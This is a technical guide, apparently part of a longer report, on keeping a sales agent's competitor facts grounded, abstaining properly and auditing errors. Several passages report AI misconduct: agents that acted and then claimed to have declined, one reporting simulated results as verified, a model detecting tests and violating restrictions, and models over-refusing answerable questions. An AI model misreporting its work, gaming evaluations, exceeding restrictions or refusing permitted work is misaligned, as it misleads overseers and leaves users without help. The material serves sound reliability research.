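| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
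| Supported claims | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

The checker flags about 93 claims, and slightly under half of them (49%) are unsupported. Among the claims that pass, 5 of about 907, or 0.55%, are unsupported, compared with 5% before the check. At two minutes per claim, reviewers need about three hours to read the flagged claims, instead of 33 hours to read them all.

Half the flags that reviewers check in those three hours are false alarms. If the firm improves the agent so that only 10 claims in 1,000 are unsupported, the checker flags 9 of them and 49.5 supported ones. Errors fall by 80%, but the reviewers' work falls by only 37%, and five in six flags are now false alarms. People who see that many false alarms tend to start approving everything.

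Whole messages are wrongly flagged more often than single claims. If a checker flags 5% of supported claims and these false alarms are independent, an email with ten claims, all supported, has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of being flagged at least once and held for a reviewer.

Reducing false alarms therefore helps reviewers more than catching the last few errors. With a false-alarm rate of 1% in the original example, the checker would flag about 55 claims, 83% of them unsupported. One way to get closer to that rate is to use exact comparison for every claim that has a field in the record and a model only for the remaining prose.

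### Whether the data can answer the question

A checker works on a finished draft, but the agent can often tell before writing that the record has no answer. For a field in a table, software only has to test whether the field has a value and whether its validity interval includes today. Documents are harder to test, because a passage can be about Halden's security without mentioning a certificate.

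*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Sufficient text lets the agent give an answer that is faithful to the text, but the answer doesn't have to be correct. An old price list is sufficient for a question about Halden's price even if the price has changed.

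With this definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then found that when the text was insufficient, models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining, but 35% to 62% of their answers were right. Some of the right answers came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The researchers advise against making a general assistant abstain every time the text is insufficient, because it would lose all of these right answers. An agent that must be able to trace each price should accept that loss and abstain.

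Instructing a model to abstain isn't enough to stop unsupported answers. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions for which the documents gave insufficient evidence, and refused up to 30% of those for which the evidence was sufficient.

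Chen and colleagues built a separate checker that reads only the question and the retrieved passages. It tests whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them contains an answer, and whether a small language model rates them sufficient as a set. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages from the same example, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, against 78.4% for a leading commercial model (chance is 50%). It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics chip, so a firm could run it on every search. But its ranking accuracy fell to 68.4% on the hardest of six datasets, and someone still has to choose the checker score below which the agent declines to answer.

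*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studies search tools that refuse when they probably don't have the answer, and finds that the wording of the refusal determines whether the agent declines to answer. When the Halden lookup finds nothing, it should therefore return a full sentence such as "The record has no information on this company's certificates", and the firm should test a few wordings.

### Confidence from repeated answers

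Another way to spot a guess is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and see whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so its answers would fail this test. Software first has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "$40 a seat" and "forty dollars per user". The share of answers in the largest group is then a rough confidence score. If eight answers out of ten are $40, the score is 80%.

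This can get expensive. Joren and colleagues used a version that samples 20 answers and then asks the model five times whether an answer is correct. It cost too much to run on commercial models, so they asked those models to state a probability instead.

The more serious weakness is that repeated sampling measures how stable an answer is, and a model can repeat the same invented answer every time. If Halden's entry reaches the model as "Security certificate: None", all ten answers may be "not certified", which would score 100%. Even a model that writes "not certified" only 95% of the time will give that answer five times in a row in 77% of cases (0.95^5). The answers also agree when every run reads the same wrong web page.

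This gap can be large. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that judge a generated answer, using questions about invented news that no model could have learned in training. The methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 50% to 52% of the time, which is roughly chance. Their own checker, which doesn't use the answer at all, did so 77% of the time.

SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, had the highest overall accuracy in Amazon's test, 83.8%, which seems to contradict this. But the test favored SelfCheckGPT because the researchers had planted most of the errors, and a model answering the same questions from scratch had no particular reason to repeat them. An agent is more likely to repeat errors it made itself.

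Confidence is still useful when combined with other evidence. Joren and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict hallucinations from the confidence score and a yes-or-no label for whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. At the same rate of answering, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points over confidence alone, although the label added nothing for one combination of model and dataset.

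### How sure the agent should be before acting

Suppose a right action gains the firm 1 unit, a wrong one loses it 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the action is right, acting is worth p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9 on average. This is positive only if p is above 0.9, so the agent should act only when it is more than 90% sure. For a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is L/(G + L).

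The threshold changes if the alternative to acting isn't worth 0. If the agent can ask an analyst who always knows the answer, and the interruption subtracts 0.2, asking is worth 0.8. Acting is then better only if 10p − 9 > 0.8, or p > 98%. If the customer's deadline is in an hour and doing nothing is worth −1, the threshold drops to 80%. Different actions therefore need different thresholds, and sending an email that nobody can recall should have a higher one than writing a draft that a salesperson will read.

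The rule works only if the agent's reported probabilities match how often it is right. If it reports 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, it will act, and its average result will be 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 per action. To check for this, the firm can collect past actions for which the agent reported about 95% and count how many were right.

Software should apply the threshold, because models don't reliably follow one given in their instructions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to answer only above a stated confidence level. The prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to generate 20 rewordings to find one that worked.

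### How well models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the standard reference, tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some questions had a false premise, and others left out essential information, such as one that asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often than the versions without it, even on mathematics.

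Models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but don't act on them. This fits the argument that tests reward guessing. But a carefully written instruction made models in AbstentionBench abstain more, without many more unnecessary refusals.

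Those models are now old, but tests from 2026 found similar problems. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft and let them search a March 2025 copy of its wiki. The answers to 300 questions were only on pages created later.

| What the model could do | Correctly abstained | Accuracy on 700 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
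| Answer from memory | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Search once | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Search up to three times | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped a lot, but letting the model search again made it worse at abstaining and barely improved its answers. In one case, a model correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. An agent that keeps searching for Halden Systems could likewise use a result about Halden Software. A firm should limit repeat searches, or at least require the same identifier in each result.

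Many failures in this test were claims that something didn't exist. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model answered 0 points because it was "not a recognized item in the game". The game had since added the armour, which gives 4 points. This is the same mistake as answering "not certified" because a certificate is missing. Newer and larger models were not significantly better at avoiding such errors.

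*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether agents that act will stop when they should. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that are identical except for one detail, such as a missing instruction or a failed tool, that should make the agent stop. An agent passed a pair only if it completed one task and declined the other, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined.

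Agents were no better at declining tasks that would change data than at declining tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it carried out the action or delivered the result and then told the user that it had declined. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's result. Conflicting evidence was the hardest case, with an average score of 28%. These results support putting the threshold in front of the tool, where the agent can't skip it.

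### The case against declining too often

An agent that refuses every question will never invent a fact, and some remedies make agents refuse more often. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before that training, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The training had mostly made it more reluctant to answer, and other models had answered many of the questions it declined.

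Some of the newest commercial models also decline often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention rates by only 5 percentage points on average. Abstention rates therefore depended much more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

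Not all of those abstentions were mistakes, because a model may be unable to tell which choice is right. That reason doesn't apply to the Halden agent when the price is in its input. If it declines anyway, the salesperson will look for a price in an old slide deck or ask a chatbot that has no access to the record. The firm will then have the same problem it started with, and no log of what happened. A count of hallucinations doesn't capture this harm, so the firm should also track how often the agent declines questions that the record answers.

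The agent can often avoid choosing between answering and declining by answering in part. If a salesperson asks about Halden's price and certificate, the agent should give the price with its source and date, say that the record has nothing on certificates, and mention that the salesperson can ask the owner of that field.

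## When the record is wrong, out of date or contradicts itself

In the earlier case, Halden raised its price from $40 to $45 on 1 March, but nobody at the firm noticed, so the agent still quoted $40 in an email to a customer on 10 March. A claim checker would pass that email because it matches the record. This error is harder to catch than the invented $55 because the email cites a real source, and a salesperson who opens the saved copy of Halden's price list will find $40 there.

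The better the grounding, the more reliably the agent passes on whatever errors the record contains, so it matters how many there are.

### How fast a record goes out of date

Suppose 2% of the facts in the record change each month, and the owners check every field every six months. Right after a check, nothing is out of date. Just before the next one, 11.4% of the facts are (1 − 0.98^6). The average over the six months is about 5.8%. Multiplying the monthly rate by half the number of months between checks gives a quick estimate, here 6%.

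| Months between checks | Out of date on average | Out of date just before a check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| 12 | 11.2% | 21.5% |

A comparison usually states several facts, so the chance that at least one is out of date is higher than the 5.8% rate for a single fact. If it states ten, and the owners check each on its own schedule, the chance is about 45% (1 − 0.942^10).

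Prices change much more often than legal names, so checking every field on the same schedule wastes effort. If every outdated entry does the same harm, a fixed number of checks prevents the most harm when each field is checked in proportion to the square root of its rate of change. A price that changes nine times as often as a legal name should therefore be checked three times as often.

This estimate leaves out entries that were wrong from the start, for instance because the analyst typed $400. Such errors don't accumulate over time, but checking review dates won't reveal them.

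### What wrong data does to a model's answers

A model could limit the damage by noticing that an entry looks wrong. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, tested how well models do this. The researchers, who work at Amazon, took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, and turned each into a short reference article that stated the right answer. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, with four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

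- **Wrong fact:** a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one.
- **Contradiction:** the right answer stays, but an added sentence asserts a different one.
- **Mistyped number:** a digit in the answer changes, but the article still marks the right option (A, B, C or D).
- **Filler:** a few added sentences wander off the topic.

Five models answered 700 questions without documents, with clean articles, with articles damaged in each way, and with a mixture of all of these. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three levels of severity.

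| Model | No documents | Clean | Wrong fact | Contradiction | Mistyped number | Filler | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
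| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

Clean articles raised every model's score to at least 98.6%, while wrong facts lowered every model's score below what it got without documents. Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 30%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Filler did little to lower scores.

Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents but 45 points lower when given wrong facts. A firm therefore can't identify a model that is robust to wrong facts by testing it without documents. Testing with clean data doesn't help either, because all five models scored within 1.4 points of each other.

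The severity of a wrong fact made almost no difference. Among contradictions, medium ones harmed four of the five models the most. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41% with medium contradictions and 56% with either subtle or obvious ones. But severity was set only by instructing the model that wrote the articles, and no person checked the result, so this pattern may not mean much.

The results in two of the milder columns are less reassuring than they look. A model can ignore a mistyped number when the article still marks the right option, but a salesperson who reads $400 has nothing marking the right figure. In the mixture, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged, but three of the four kinds of damage leave the right answer somewhere in the passage.

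The study has other limits. It used only multiple-choice questions, and a single model wrote all the errors. That model comes from the same company as two of the five models tested. The exam questions are also probably in the models' training data, so the models often had the right answer in memory to help them reject a wrong article. They are unlikely to have Halden's price in memory, so they would probably accept a wrong one more often.

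### Documents that used to be right

Many errors in a real record are statements that used to be true. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official guidance in law, medicine, software and online platform policy. For example, American courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades under a doctrine that the Supreme Court ended in 2024.

The researchers first asked the model each question without documents and kept the questions it got right. They then added one outdated document and counted how many of the right answers it overturned. The main comparison used medical questions and two small open models.

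| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| An outdated document with its year | 30% overturned | 37% overturned |
| The same, with an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge | 66% overturned | 75% overturned |

In each model, the instruction made another 19 answers wrong and corrected none. Larger models were no safer. With a similar instruction, an outdated document overturned 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct answers on medicine and 85% of Qwen2.5 72B's. The models also followed up-to-date documents almost every time, so their mistake was treating current and outdated documents alike.

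GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct answers on medicine, but only 12 of 46 on law. The paper doesn't state which instruction GPT-5.5 received, but it reports the result alongside those obtained with the instruction to follow the document. The medicine figure therefore probably doesn't show what would happen under a neutral prompt.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can use dates. They chose 50 reversals with a known end date and showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old advice was right on the earlier date and wrong on the later one. With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B switched answers in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. When the input also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50. Llama switched in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. The smaller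 models improved much less.

A firm should therefore send the model each value's end date along with the value, or have software leave out expired values. But neither would have helped on 10 March, because the record lists $40 with no known end date. The experiment supplied an end date, which an outdated record lacks.

The record does contain the date of the last check, 54 days earlier. Since models make so little use of bare dates, software should apply a rule, for example that no price last checked more than 30 days ago may go to a customer. This rule would have stopped the email. If the analyst checks prices only once a quarter, the rule would also block every price for about two thirds of the time, so the firm would have to check more often or let the agent look for a newer source.

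Search software can also favour newer documents. The study's version weighted a document's year and its similarity to the question equally, and added a small bonus for wording that showed it replaced earlier advice. With correct dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, but outdated documents still overturned more than half of the right answers in all four tests. Without dates the gains mostly disappeared, and with wrong dates the search never chose the up-to-date document. Dates can easily go wrong. For example, copying last year's price list to a new folder may give the file today's date.

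### The model's memory against the record

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how six models respond when a document contradicts their memory. They asked 1,294 questions and altered the answers in the accompanying documents, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

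Models were less likely to accept an altered value when they had been confident in their own answer or when the value was far off. For example, when the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, GPT-4o accepted a document's figure of 45 mg but not 300 mg. Models are therefore more likely to accept small, plausible errors, and an outdated price is usually an error of this kind.

Wu and colleagues also tried to correct this by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the document, and keeping the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But when the document was right, the model gave a wrong answer from memory more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

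A firm faces the same trade-off when it writes an agent's instructions. Telling the model to use only the record makes it less likely to invent a price, but also less likely to reject a wrong one. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the second effect in fifteen systems. It used questions that each system had answered correctly from memory, then edited one statement in a document to support a wrong answer. A strict instruction told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while a loose one allowed it to overrule them.

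On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time under the strict instruction and 8% under the loose one. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 16% and 6%. Averaged over all fifteen systems, the strict instruction raised that rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. With unedited documents, average accuracy on the trivia questions was practically the same under both instructions.

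This seems to favour the loose instruction, but every question in the test came with a document that contained an answer. The Halden agent also gets questions that the record can't answer, such as the one about the certificate, and letting it use its memory would make it more likely to answer those from memory.

The loose instruction may also help less with a database than with a document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed one false sentence before each question and gave no instruction about which source to trust. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first stated their own answers, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The edited passages in the trivia test still contained other clues to the right answer, which may explain why models resisted them more often. An entry such as "list price: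 40" contains no such clues, so a firm should assume that the model will accept whatever is in the field.

Whether the model should trust its memory over the record depends on the kind of fact. Suppose 94% of the record's entries are correct, and the model remembers 10% of competitors' prices correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, only the record is right in 84.6% of cases (0.94 × 0.90) and only the memory is right in 0.6% (0.06 × 0.10). When exactly one of them is right, the record is right 141 times out of 142. For the capitals of countries, where the memory might be right 99% of the time, the memory is about six times as likely as the record to be the one that is right.

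A sales record contains few facts like capital cities, so the Halden agent should never replace an entry with something from memory. A recent page on Halden's website is much better evidence than memory that an entry is wrong. The agent then has to notice that the page and the record disagree, and act on it.

### Noticing a conflict and carrying on

Agents are bad at acting on such disagreements. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tools that returned plausible but wrong results. Some of the planted search results had once been correct, such as the name of a former German chancellor. The agents passed on the wrong value from a web search 68% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without tools, they did so 56% of the time. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, passed on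 the wrong value about half the time.

Across the search tests and others in which a tool ran code, only about 4% of the answers that repeated a wrong value warned the user. But when two Qwen models reported a wrong number from the code tool, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of cases for one model and 96% for the other, and it usually contained the right number too.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar behavior in failed runs of longer tasks. In 68 of these runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the mistake before its effects appeared, but agents acted on it in only 7. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. Agents sometimes replanned or retried, but this never fully removed the mistaken belief, so the same problem tended to return in another form.

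A single database can also hold conflicting entries. In 74 tasks from *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a personal assistant's data held both an expired and a current entry for the same contact, and the user asked for the expired one. The assistant had to notice and resolve the conflict before contacting anyone, or it could send a message to an address the person no longer used. Success rates for the nine models ranged from 23% for gpt-oss-120b to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash.

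Better instructions help a little. Yang, Song and colleagues tested three on six of their models, with these results for web search:

| Added instruction | Right answers when the search was correct | Wrong values passed on when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 90.9% | 67.6% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 94.2% | 70.0% |
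| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% | 72.0% |

The instruction to verify looks like the best choice because it did not reduce accuracy, but the agents still passed on most of the wrong values. Labelling a search result as low-reliability had about the same effect, with a rate of 70.3%.

A prompt can also ask the model to write down the document's answer and its own answer separately, then find the claim on which they differ. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on documents containing planted errors. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%, though simply telling the model to watch for conflicts raised it to 73.5%. The gains came from documents with swapped names or logical contradictions. When the error was a shift in time, accuracy was 71.3% with the method and 68.8% without it, a difference within the margin of error,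 so the method may do little to catch an outdated price.

### What to do with a conflict

Since the firm can't rely on the model to act, software should compare the values wherever it can. The firm then has to decide what happens when they differ.

| Response | Where it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| State when the value was valid | Old values with a known end | Changes that nobody has recorded |
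| Show both values and their sources | A reader who can judge between them | An email to a customer, who can't |
| Let the agent flag the entry but not replace it | Any disagreement with an outside source | The wrong value stays until someone acts |
| Send the conflict to the field's owner | Facts that many people use | Each conflict takes up the owner's time |

Flagging a newer price takes an analyst's time, but it can leave fewer errors than using the price automatically. Suppose the record lists 100 competitors' prices, of which 6 are out of date, and the agent checks them all against the web. It finds the new price for 5 of the 6. It also finds a different figure for 10 of the 94 correct entries, because the page shows another edition or currency, or because a reseller wrote it. If the agent always used the web's figure, it would fix 5 errors and introduce 10, leaving 11 wrong prices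 instead of 6. If it instead flagged the 15 disagreements, and an analyst spent four minutes on each and judged them all correctly, only one price would still be wrong after an hour.

*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) gives usable instructions for showing both values. If a fact has changed over time, the answer keeps the old and new values and marks which is historical. If the conflict is unresolved, the model must name the competing values and may not silently choose one. A program then rejects any answer that chooses one value without listing the conflict's identifier. This program is the part most worth copying because it works even when the model doesn't follow the instructions, but it depends on an earlier step having detected the conflict.

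Some common ways of settling conflicts automatically are risky for prices. A prompt in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tells the model to prioritise documents it retrieved more recently. An agent following that prompt would prefer last year's slide deck to the current price list if it opened the deck after the list. Counting how many sources agree is no safer, and *ConflictRAG* (2026) acknowledges that its own consistency score may favour a wrong majority. If five slide decks copied $40 from the record, their agreement adds no evidence that $40 is still right.

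The owner of the field can settle the conflict for everyone, but only if the report contains enough to act on. It should give both values, their sources and dates, and how often the agent has used the entry recently, so that the owner can deal with the most heavily used entries first. In the meantime, software can mark the entry as disputed so that the next salesperson's agent doesn't send out the same $40 figure an hour later.

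### Copies that outlast a correction

Correcting the field doesn't correct its copies. Suppose a search index refreshes once a week, a weekly summary takes its prices from the index, and a cache keeps answers based on the summary for seven days. Each can copy the old price just before its source changes, so in the worst case the agent could still be quoting $40 three weeks after the analyst entered $45.

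The simplest remedy is not to copy prices. A summary can link to the price field, and software can fill in the current value whenever somebody opens the summary. Where copies are unavoidable, each should carry the identifier and version of the entry it came from, so that software can delete every copy when the entry changes.

Some systems save a model's internal state after it reads a long document, then reuse that state so the model doesn't have to reread the document for every question. This precomputed memory is much harder to correct than other copies of a record because it has no field, such as a price, that somebody could edit. The firm can rebuild the memory or place a correction next to it in the model's input.

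In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested such corrections on Llama 3.1 8B. Each text contained one outdated fact, and each question required the model to combine two facts. The test kept only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the outdated one. With a single correction beside the old material, the model gave the right answer about a third of the time. When the model received 512 updates, including the correction, the rate fell below a tenth. A single correction worked almost equally well whether the model reread the old text or used its saved state.

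The wording of the correction mattered far more. When the correction repeated the question it was meant to answer, the model used it more than 90% of the time. But when Shepard put a false value in the same form, the model adopted that 88% of the time. Repeating the question makes the model more likely to use an update, but no better at detecting whether the update is correct. Someone could exploit this by planting a false value, so the firm should restrict who can write to the copies as well as to the record.

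Rebuilding works better but takes more compute. In another experiment, Shepard trained compressed memories of patient records and added one new record at a time. Training only on the new record took about a fifteenth of the compute of a full rebuild, but after 13 such updates the memory was no better than one that had never been updated. Mixing in half of the older training material preserved the quality with about half the compute of a full rebuild. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may handle corrections better. A firm can avoid the problem by using precomputed memory only for material that rarely changes, such as product manuals, and looking up prices each time.

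### Correcting Halden's price

With these measures in place, the agent handles the request of 10 March differently. The lookup returns $40 with a note that the price was last checked 54 days ago, which exceeds the 30-day limit, so the agent opens Halden's price page and finds $45 per seat. A program compares the two figures, marks the entry as disputed and sends both to the analyst with a saved copy of the page. The salesperson sees "$40 on Halden's price list of 15 January, $45 on its website today", and the email to the customer is put on hold.

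The analyst confirms that the page covers the standard edition in US dollars, then enters $45 as valid from 1 March. Future lookups will use that start date, and software can also use it to search the logs for every run since 1 March that returned $40, delete the cached answers and list the emails that quoted the old price. A salesperson then has to decide which customers need a correction.

If Halden doesn't publish its prices, the agent has no page to check, and the firm may not learn of the increase until a customer mentions it. Until then, the agent should give the salesperson the $40 figure only with its source and date.

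## Measuring whether the grounding works

After all this work, the firm still doesn't know how often its agent gets something wrong, and many other firms don't either. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an October survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Of those surveyed, 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output, yet 58% said they could reliably catch an invented answer. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% (56 + 58 − 100) said they could reliably catch invented answers but could not measure quality.

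### Choosing the questions

Most test questions should be picked at random from the past few months of the agent's log and left in the salespeople's own words. Questions written by the agent's builders tend to use the same terms as the database, which makes them too easy. A random sample also includes each kind of question about as often as salespeople ask it, so the test's error rate estimates the one they experience.

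Such a sample contains few of the situations in which agents invent most, so the firm adds some of its own.

| Kind of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | What does Halden charge per seat? | $45, with source and date |
| Answer missing from the record | Does Halden have a security certificate? | The record has nothing on this |
| False premise | When did a larger rival buy Halden? | The record lists no such purchase |
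| Company that doesn't exist | What does Haldane Metrics charge? | No company of that name in the record |
| Record altered in a test copy | What does Halden charge per seat? (The copy lists $47) | $47 |

Even strong models sometimes fail to reject false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview rejected them 80.0% of the time and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7% of the time.

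The altered copy is the most direct test of grounding. The new price should appear nowhere else, because an answer of $45 then shows that the agent used its memory, a cached answer or another copy of the data. The agent should have no access to email or the live database during this test. If it can still open Halden's website, it may correctly report that the two prices disagree, so the firm should turn off web access or count that response as a pass.

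Deleting the price from the copy creates a second version of the same question. As in AgentAbstain, the agent passes the pair only if it gets both versions right. Here, it must give the correct price when the copy contains it and decline to answer when it doesn't.

The firm should test the whole agent, with the instructions, tools and software that salespeople use, because these can affect the results as much as the model does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes an extreme case in which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI's.

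Test questions should also look like ordinary work. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, Wheatley (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found evidence that the model could detect when it was being tested. A name like "Test Company 1" makes a test easy to detect. The builders also shouldn't see all the questions, because they may correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

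### Scoring each answer twice

Software first compares each answer with the record as it stood when the agent ran. A person then looks up the same fact outside the record, for example on Halden's price list or in the company register. They shouldn't see the agent's answer first, because after reading $40 they may too readily accept an old page that lists $40. If nobody can find out what Halden charges, the result is "unknown", and the firm should report the number of unknowns instead of counting them as correct.

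Looking up facts takes the most time, but many questions concern the same fact. If 500 questions involve 150 different facts and each fact takes six minutes to check, the work takes 15 hours.

The firm also has to decide whether to count claims or whole answers. In a chart from the time of GPT-5, OpenAI reported that 12.7% of the claims made by its o3 model were wrong, but 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. For the later GPT-5.2 Thinking, Aigazine, an AI news site, gives figures of 0.8% and 5.8%. A salesperson acts on the whole answer, so the rate per answer is more useful here. The rate per claim can also fall without the agent correcting any errors. If one of the five claims in an answer is wrong, adding five obvious facts halves the rate.

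### An audit of 500 questions

Suppose the firm draws 500 questions about competitors at random from its log and scores the answers both ways. It leaves the added questions out of this count because it chose how many to add, and including them would distort the overall rate.

| Result | Questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, supported by the record | 430 | None |
| Answer matches the record, but the record is wrong | 20 | The field's owner corrects the entry and checks similar ones more often |
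| Wrong answer that the record doesn't support | 15 | The builders trace the value in the log, then fix the search or restrict what the model can write |
| Agent declined, and the record had no answer | 25 | None in the agent; the owner may want to fill the gap |
| Agent declined, but the record had the answer | 10 | The builders fix the name matching or the lookup, or lower the threshold for answering |

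The agent answered 465 questions and got 35 wrong (7.5%). Of those errors, 20 (57%) came from the data, so a better model would have repeated them. The firm should report the error rate together with the share of questions answered, here 93%, because an agent can lower its error rate by declining more questions.

The agent gave unsupported answers to 15 questions, or 3% of the total, but the rate may be much higher on questions that the record can't answer. Suppose 12 of the 15 were questions of this kind. There were 37 such questions (12 + 25), so the agent invented an answer to about a third of them. It did so for only three of the 463 questions that the record could answer. If salespeople start asking about certificates more often, the overall rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed.

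The audit also helps the firm choose what to fix first. Correcting the 20 data errors would cut the error rate to 3.2% (15 of 465). A model that never invented anything would decline the 12 questions without an answer and get the other three right, leaving 20 errors in 453 answers, or 4.4%. The data is therefore the better place to start, and correcting it also helps everyone else who uses the record.

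Actions need a separate audit, because an agent can state every fact correctly and still take an action nobody authorized. Wheatley reports that GPT-6.1 Terra violated restrictions in nearly 30% of OpenAI's simulated runs. For the Halden agent, a reviewer would check whether each saved change and each email was authorized and had a source, and whether each email went to the right recipient.

### How many questions are enough

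Another 500 questions from the same log would give a slightly different result. With 35 errors in 465 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate is about 5% to 10%. The share of errors that come from the data is much less certain, with an interval of 41% to 72%, because it is estimated from only 35 cases.

A test with no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, this is about 5%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above roughly 1%. An agent that answers 2,000 questions a month could still make up to about 20 errors a month. The 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

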